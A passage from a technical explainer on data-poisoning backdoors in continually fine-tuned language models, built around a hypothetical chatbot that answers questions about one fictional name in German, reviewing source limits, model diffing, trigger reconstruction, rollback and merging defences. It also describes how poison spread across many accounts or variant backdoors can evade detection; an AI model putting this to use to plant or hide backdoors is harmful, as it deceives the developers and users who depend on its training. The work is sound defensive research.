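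The trial should therefore use the same mixture of data as the planned update and start from the current model, which may already have learned part of a backdoor. This takes about as much compute as the update itself. A batch that was harmless in one mixture needs testing again in another. Even with the right mixture, the developer would still have to find the trigger in the trial model to detect the backdoor.

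The same problem can arise when developers train one model on the outputs of several specialised models. Clarke and colleagues suggest that if one of those models has an unwanted trait, its outputs could act as the poison, its subject area as the trigger and the other models' outputs as the clean data. Checking each model's outputs separately might not reveal the problem.

### Recording where each example came from

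A record of sources can include the account that sent each conversation, the model version that answered, the person or program that rated the answer, and any outside text an agent read. A developer who finds one poisoned example can use the record to find everything else from the same source, though the record does not stop poisoning by itself.

The record should be separate from the training text, because a tag that appears only on one source's examples could become a trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such tags and templates before mixing data, though they have not tested this.

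A record is also useful only if the developer trained on the data it lists. *PoTS* (2025) proposes a way for an outsider to check whether a sequence of training steps matches the declared data. In tests on four models with at most 1.5 billion weights, undeclared poison at a rate of about 10% produced a marked shift in most models, but one showed it only at 50%. The check guards against a dishonest developer or contractor but not against a dishonest user, because the steps will still match if the Marsh conversations are in the declared data.

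### Limiting each source's contribution

A developer who records the source of each example can limit how much any one source contributes, either as a percentage of the data or as an absolute number of examples. A percentage limit allows more poison as the service grows, but Souly and colleagues found that the amount an attacker needs hardly grows. The table compares a limit of 0.1% with a limit of five examples, for an attacker who needs 50 poisoned examples.

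| Examples in the update | Allowed per account at 0.1% | Accounts needed at 0.1% | Accounts needed with a limit of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

Under the percentage limit, an attacker needs only one account once the update reaches 50,000 examples, while the absolute limit always requires ten. Both limits work without recognising the poison, so they are equally effective against examples that no filter would flag.

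In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, however, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the percentage mattered rather than the number. Rando and Tramèr's results on preference data also suggested that the percentage might matter. An absolute limit is still safe in those cases, because five examples become a smaller percentage of the dataset as it grows, whereas a percentage limit is safe only if the percentage is what matters. For very small datasets, where five examples could be a large percentage, a developer could apply whichever limit is lower.

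The limit should cover everything an account has contributed since the vetted checkpoint, because under the accumulation model, resetting it every week could let a backdoor build up. It also has to be low. A limit of 200, like the one OpenAI set on each customer's prompts for InstructGPT, would let a single account supply all 50 examples in the table. But under a low limit, a customer with thousands of useful conversations would contribute only a handful.

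### Poison spread across many contributors

An absolute limit of c examples per account forces an attacker who needs T examples to use at least T/c accounts, but it does not limit the total across accounts. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studied poison that reaches a model through many honest contributors.

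In federated learning, each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the weight changes to a central server, which averages them. In this February 2026 study, ten honest clients fine-tuned models with 7 billion weights to answer factual questions, and some of them had unknowingly picked up poisoned examples from outside sources. If λ is the strength of the backdoor in an affected client's update, that update is roughly

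(1 − λ) · (change for the ordinary task) + λ · (change for the backdoor) + noise

If a share ρ of the clients are affected, each with a backdoor change of strength λ, the average contains that change at a strength of about ρλ. Averaging partly cancels the noise, while the backdoor changes add up, so keeping λ small for each client does little good if ρ is large.

When every client's data was 2% poisoned, the attack success rate was above 70%, and at 6% it was around 95%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly. In another experiment, where 10% of each affected client's data was poisoned, the success rate was below 1% with one affected client and just over 60% with four. Four such clients bring the poisoned share of all the data to about 4%. Spreading 2% evenly was therefore at least as effective as concentrating twice as much in four clients, so forcing an attacker to spread the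 poison out does not necessarily weaken the attack.

Zhao and colleagues also tested defences that look for unusual updates. Two of them, Krum and FreqFed, kept the attack's success rate near zero when fewer than half the clients were affected, and reduced ordinary accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. They failed when more than half were affected, because most updates then contained some poison and it no longer made an update unusual. Zhao and colleagues call existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, which is too strong given how well these two worked when fewer than half the clients were affected.

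The comparison with a live stream is imperfect. The study did not vary dataset size, and even 2% is a far larger share than the Marsh attacker supplies. The successful defences also compared ten clients that each had plenty of data. An account with a single conversation provides only one noisy gradient, which would be much harder to recognise as unusual.

The study shows that counting conversations by account is sometimes a mistake. If a hundred honest users ask a coding agent to work with the same public repository, a limit per account treats their conversations as coming from a hundred sources, although the text that shaped them came from one. A developer who has recorded what the agent read can apply the limit to the repository instead. But if an attacker uses many accounts and writes each conversation separately, the conversations have no such shared source. The developer could then limit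 the number of conversations on any one subject, but that would also discard honest English conversations about Marsh, which are the clean data most likely to weaken the backdoor.

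## Finding hidden conditions in an updated model and undoing them

If some poisoned data gets past the screening, the developer has to look for the backdoor in the updated model. A backdoor barely changes the model's average drift, so researchers have tried to work out what the training taught the model, often without an input that contains the trigger.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

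Model diffing is the study of what changed between two versions of a model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests three ways of comparing the versions: by their weights, by their internal activity on ordinary text, and by their next-token probabilities. Each comparison produces a ranked list of words that the fine-tuning seems to have promoted. If fine-tuning has given a model a hidden tendency to talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

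The weight comparison did best overall. It uses the matrices through which each layer adds to the model's running internal state. The program subtracts the old matrix from the new one and splits the difference into simple parts:

ΔW = W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern of activity inside the layer, the matching u is what the layer adds to the state when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the link between them. The team kept the four strongest parts of each matrix. To turn u into words, they multiplied it by another matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the last layer, on average over ordinary text. They then scored every token by how much the change would favour it and combined the lists from different layers.

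The team built five backdoors into a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Three used trigger strings. One string made the model repeat a hostile phrase, another made it bring whales into its answers, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. The other two used topics as triggers. The model brought up whales when asked about classical music, and gave negative judgements when asked about one public figure. The team trained the harmful-compliance backdoor with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which made six settings. They also made a low-trace version of each, which showed fewer signs of the behaviour on ordinary prompts, for a total of 12. As controls, they trained models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers.

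The table shows how high the best-placed word describing the behaviour ranked among 72,558 words.

| Backdoor | Weights, ordinary version | Weights, low-trace version | Weights, control | Outputs, ordinary version | Outputs, low-trace version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile phrase | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 2 | 789 |
| Whales, after a string | 1 | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 4 | 44 | 895 | 382 |
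| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16,100 | 4,225 |
| Whales, on a topic | 4 | 3 | 730 | 1 | 274 |
| Negative judgements | 20 | 1 | 3,143 | 116 | 31,740 |

The weight comparison put a telling word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The team knew which words to look for, so this isn't a 92% detection rate. An auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list where the next words are "the" and "for". With LoRA, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model, so they show only that the fine-tuning was related to refusals. The team also didn't test a model fine-tuned to discuss whales for a good reason, which would probably produce a similar list.

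The output comparison matched the weight comparison on three of the ordinary backdoors but found none of the three in their low-trace versions. Two other variants of the whale backdoor, designed to evade the weight comparison, reduced the backdoor's rank in that comparison from 1 to 101 and 261, but the output comparison still ranked a whale word first. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of method. Building any of these variants requires control over the training process, which a dishonest chatbot user doesn't have.

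For a poisoned stream, the more serious limit is the amount of poison tested. In every backdoored model, 20% to 50% of the training examples were poisoned, and the team did not test smaller shares. In an update with 0.1% poison, the strongest parts of ΔW would probably reflect what the model learned from honest users.

The team also looked for the triggers, using the matrices that read from the internal state instead of those that add to it. For the harmful-compliance and topic backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second. But it ranked almost as high in the controls, because those models had also learned to read the trigger, so an auditor would still have to add each candidate to ordinary questions and see whether the answers change. For the other two backdoors, words from the behaviour ranked first, and the triggers ranked 811th and 112th.

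### What a vetted checkpoint adds, and what the updates obscure

All these comparisons need an earlier checkpoint that the developer trusts. Subtracting its weights from the updated model's weights cancels what the model learned before that checkpoint and leaves only the changes from the updates. The developer can also test a suspicion by asking both models the same question about Elena Marsh. If only the newer one answers in German, it acquired that behavior during the updates.

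The more updates there are, the more ordinary learning the difference contains. As a rough model, suppose each ordinary update moves the weights by a random amount of typical size s along the backdoor's direction, and each poisoned update moves them by b. After T updates, the random part has grown to about s√T. How clearly the backdoor stands out depends on when the poison arrived:

poison in every update: bT / (s√T) = (b/s) · √T

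poison in one update only: b / (s√T)

With T = 30 updates, √T is about 5.5. A single burst of poison is therefore about 5.5 times harder to see against the old checkpoint than against the version just before the burst, while steady poison is about 5.5 times easier to see against the old checkpoint than against the previous version. A developer should compare each new version with both. These estimates leave out forgetting and treat ordinary learning as random, which it isn't. If honest users keep teaching the model the same things, the change they cause also grows in proportion to T, and comparing with the old checkpoint no longer makes steady poison easier to see.

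*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* proposes a way to remove some of this ordinary change. The method trains a clean reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity h on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, by minimising

average over prompts x of Σ_ℓ ‖h_ref,ℓ(x) − h_new,ℓ(x)‖²

where ℓ runs over the layers. The reference learns the ordinary changes but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. The auditor then looks for new prompts on which the imitation fails.

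One backdoor in the study responded to expressions of obsession with a series of novels. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts, and the group about the novels ranked first, although its prompts did not meet the trigger condition. The signal appeared within the first few dozen steps of training the backdoor, when it still misfired often. Early detection would help with a stream, where a backdoor may build up slowly. But the researchers included a few of the groups because they expected those prompts to be close to a trigger. The method is also little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because there are no related prompts to test. For the Marsh chatbot, the test prompts would need to include similar names or other fictional characters.

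### Reconstructing a trigger from the model alone

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step method that requires neither an earlier model nor any training data. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise poisoned examples.

First, they start a conversation without a user message and have the model continue it under 510 different sampling settings, in the hope that it will reproduce some training examples. Second, a program finds fragments of text that recur in the results. Third, they place each fragment x in front of ordinary prompts p and calculate

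L(x) = average over p of [ γ · A(x, p) + δ · H(x, p) + ζ · S(x, p) ]

A measures how much attention the model gives the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt. H is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which is low when one next word has nearly all the probability at each step. S is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the fragment. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, and γ, δ and ζ set their relative importance. Fourth, they take the ten fragments with the lowest L and check whether any changes the model's behaviour.

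The team tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The method detected 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed hostile phrase and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It failed when the second step missed the trigger or the third step left it out of the final ten.

The reconstructed trigger did not have to be exact. The smallest model responded to a single token of a five-token trigger about half the time. In one insecure-code model, the best fragment looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. That fragment was itself code, so it may have raised the rate for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

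These models were unusually good candidates for the method. Half of their training examples were poisoned (about 1,300 for the phrase and 3,500 for the code), and the team trained them until they stopped improving. Poison that a model sees once in a large stream may leave much less to extract. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a version of the extraction step on their own backdoors, and no trigger ranked higher than 2,950th. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also reports only weak evidence of memorisation in one of its models.

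Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the behaviour, but the fourth step used one test for repeated phrases and another for insecure code. Marsh's German answers would all differ from one another, so neither test would catch them, and the developer would also have to think of checking the language.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, gave the auditor that kind of hint. They built about 800 backdoored models and assumed that the auditor knows which behaviour to worry about but has no trusted earlier version. Three gradient-based search methods never found a trigger, only general-purpose jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Trying about 24,000 candidate tokens one by one did identify the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the team had put the real trigger on the list, and testing every token on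 about 150 prompts takes some 3.6 million responses per model. Qin, Hua and colleagues also worked backwards from a known behaviour, looking for triggers defined by their meaning, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

For a developer who runs a stream, the training data is a better source of candidates. They could list every name that appears in the conversations since the vetted checkpoint, ask the vetted and updated models a few questions about each, and look for names where the answers have changed qualitatively. Five questions about each of 20,000 names would be 100,000 questions per model.

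### Rolling back

Once the developer has found a backdoor, the surest repair is to return to a checkpoint from before the poisoning and train again. Rollback restores the old weights exactly, so it works however firmly the model had learned the backdoor, but it also discards any useful learning since then.

To choose the checkpoint, the developer has to know when the first poisoned example entered the training data. This can be well before the model first misbehaved, because the effect of a few examples can build up unnoticed. The developer also has to remove the poisoned examples from the later data, or retraining will teach the backdoor again. Both tasks depend on the source records and the saved training data. If neither is available, the only safe choices are the vetted checkpoint and newly collected data.

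### Training the backdoor away

A developer who needs to keep months of learning may prefer to repair the current model. More training on clean data removes some backdoors, but slowly and unreliably. Training against a known behaviour is much faster, as Souly and colleagues found with the German backdoor, and a developer who has also found the trigger can add questions about Marsh with English answers to the training data.

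Such training may fix only the cases it covers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful answers, so a model that passes a test on the original trigger may still respond to a similar one. Deleting the part of the model that recognises the trigger may not help either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that, much like the Marsh chatbot, switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off some other features suppressed it.

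Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *Lethe*, combine the backdoored model with a clean one. They start from the model as it was before the suspect fine-tuning and train a LoRA adapter on a small set of trusted examples, usually 10% of the original training data. Then they merge the two sets of weights. Their formula interpolates along an arc, but for two models that are close together it is almost the same as a weighted average:

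θ_merged ≈ (1 − t) · θ_bad + t · θ_clean

Let θ₀ be the original weights, U the useful change from the suspect fine-tuning, B the change due to the backdoor, and C the change from the clean training. Then θ_bad = θ₀ + U + B and θ_clean = θ₀ + C, so

θ_merged ≈ θ₀ + (1 − t) · (U + B) + t · C

With t at one half, merging halves the backdoor's change to the weights. The behaviour itself may shrink by more or less than half.

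Adding clean examples to a poisoned dataset works differently, because the model still trains on every poisoned example. In *Lethe* the clean model never trains on the poison, and the merge scales B down whatever its direction, but it also scales U down by the same factor. To make up for that loss, the trusted data has to cover the same material, which is easy for a single task and harder for a month of varied conversations. Merging is in effect a partial rollback of the suspect fine-tuning, and at t = 1 none of it remains.

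*Lethe* also changes the prompts. A program picks keywords from each question and adds their dictionary definitions to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. In one test on Llama 2, merging alone cut the attack success rate from 100% to 12.9%, and adding the definitions brought it down to 3.1%. The definitions do not always help. Of 20 failures that the team examined by hand, five involved the wrong sense of a word.

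The table compares attack success rates for the full method and ordinary clean fine-tuning on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Backdoor | No repair | Clean fine-tuning | *Lethe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several trigger words together (emotion labels) | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |
| Direct edit of the weights (emotion labels) | 100% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| Trigger spread over several turns (chat) | 38.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
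| Single trigger (chat) | 31.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Topic (chat) | 43.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

*Lethe* was far better on the first backdoor, and its training took 34 minutes instead of 227. On the topic backdoor, the one most like Marsh's, clean fine-tuning did just as well. On the third, a method that prunes inactive neurons before fine-tuning did better than both, at 3.5%. *Lethe* did worst on a DeepSeek model, where 16% of attacks with the spread-out trigger still worked. With another backdoor in that model, the model's score on clean inputs fell from 93% to 79%.

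The method assumes that the user kept some of the original clean data, which is reasonable when a company has sent its data to an outside firm for fine-tuning. When a model is continually fine-tuned on a stream of conversations, there may be nobody who knows which ones are clean. Chen and colleagues tried replacing the clean data with 1,600 examples written by GPT-5. On the first backdoor in the table, the attack success rate was 6.7% and accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 92.9% accuracy when they used real data.

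### A backdoor found after 30 days

Suppose the developer of the Marsh chatbot trains it on 10,000 conversations a day and saves a checkpoint every night. The vetted checkpoint is from day 0. On day 30, a user complains about a German answer. The developer asks every checkpoint 200 questions about Marsh and searches the training data for English questions with German answers. The results below are invented for a case in which an attacker began on day 6 and added five examples a day.

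| Checkpoint | Attacker's examples so far | German answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 (vetted) | 0 | 0 |
| Day 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 11 | 30 | 0 |
| Day 16 | 55 | 80 |
| Day 20 | 75 | 168 |
| Day 30 | 125 | 190 |

The developer should go back to day 5, or to day 0 if there is any doubt that the search found the earliest poison. The day-11 version never answered in German, but it had already trained on 30 poisoned examples. If the backdoor becomes noticeable at around 50 and the attacker continues, the backdoor could return within four days of restarting from day 11. Returning to day 5 undoes 25 updates, which used 250,000 conversations. The developer can deploy the day-5 version in the meantime.

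Before retraining, the developer has to remove the attacker's 125 examples, along with anything else from the same accounts. To leave fewer than 50, the developer must find at least 76, or 61%, and should aim for many more because any new poison will add to what remains.

By day 20 the chatbot was answering most questions about Marsh in German. If the developer trains on the chatbot's conversations, those answers to honest users have become poisoned examples too, in addition to the attacker's. The developer can delete them or have the day-5 model write new ones. Ratings are harder to reuse, because live reinforcement learning can't simply use ratings of answers that other versions of the model wrote, so some of that learning will have to wait for new ratings.

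The developer should then rerun the original safety evaluation on the retrained model and add a new set of questions about Marsh. If none of 200 answers is in German, the true rate of German answers could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 questions, that limit falls to 0.1%. The questions should include misspellings, similar names and other fictional characters, and the developer should also check for switches to languages other than German. The same attacker may also have planted a second backdoor, so the developer should test the names and topics in the deleted conversations in the same way. The Marsh questions should stay in the evaluation for every later update, since the attacker may still have unidentified accounts.
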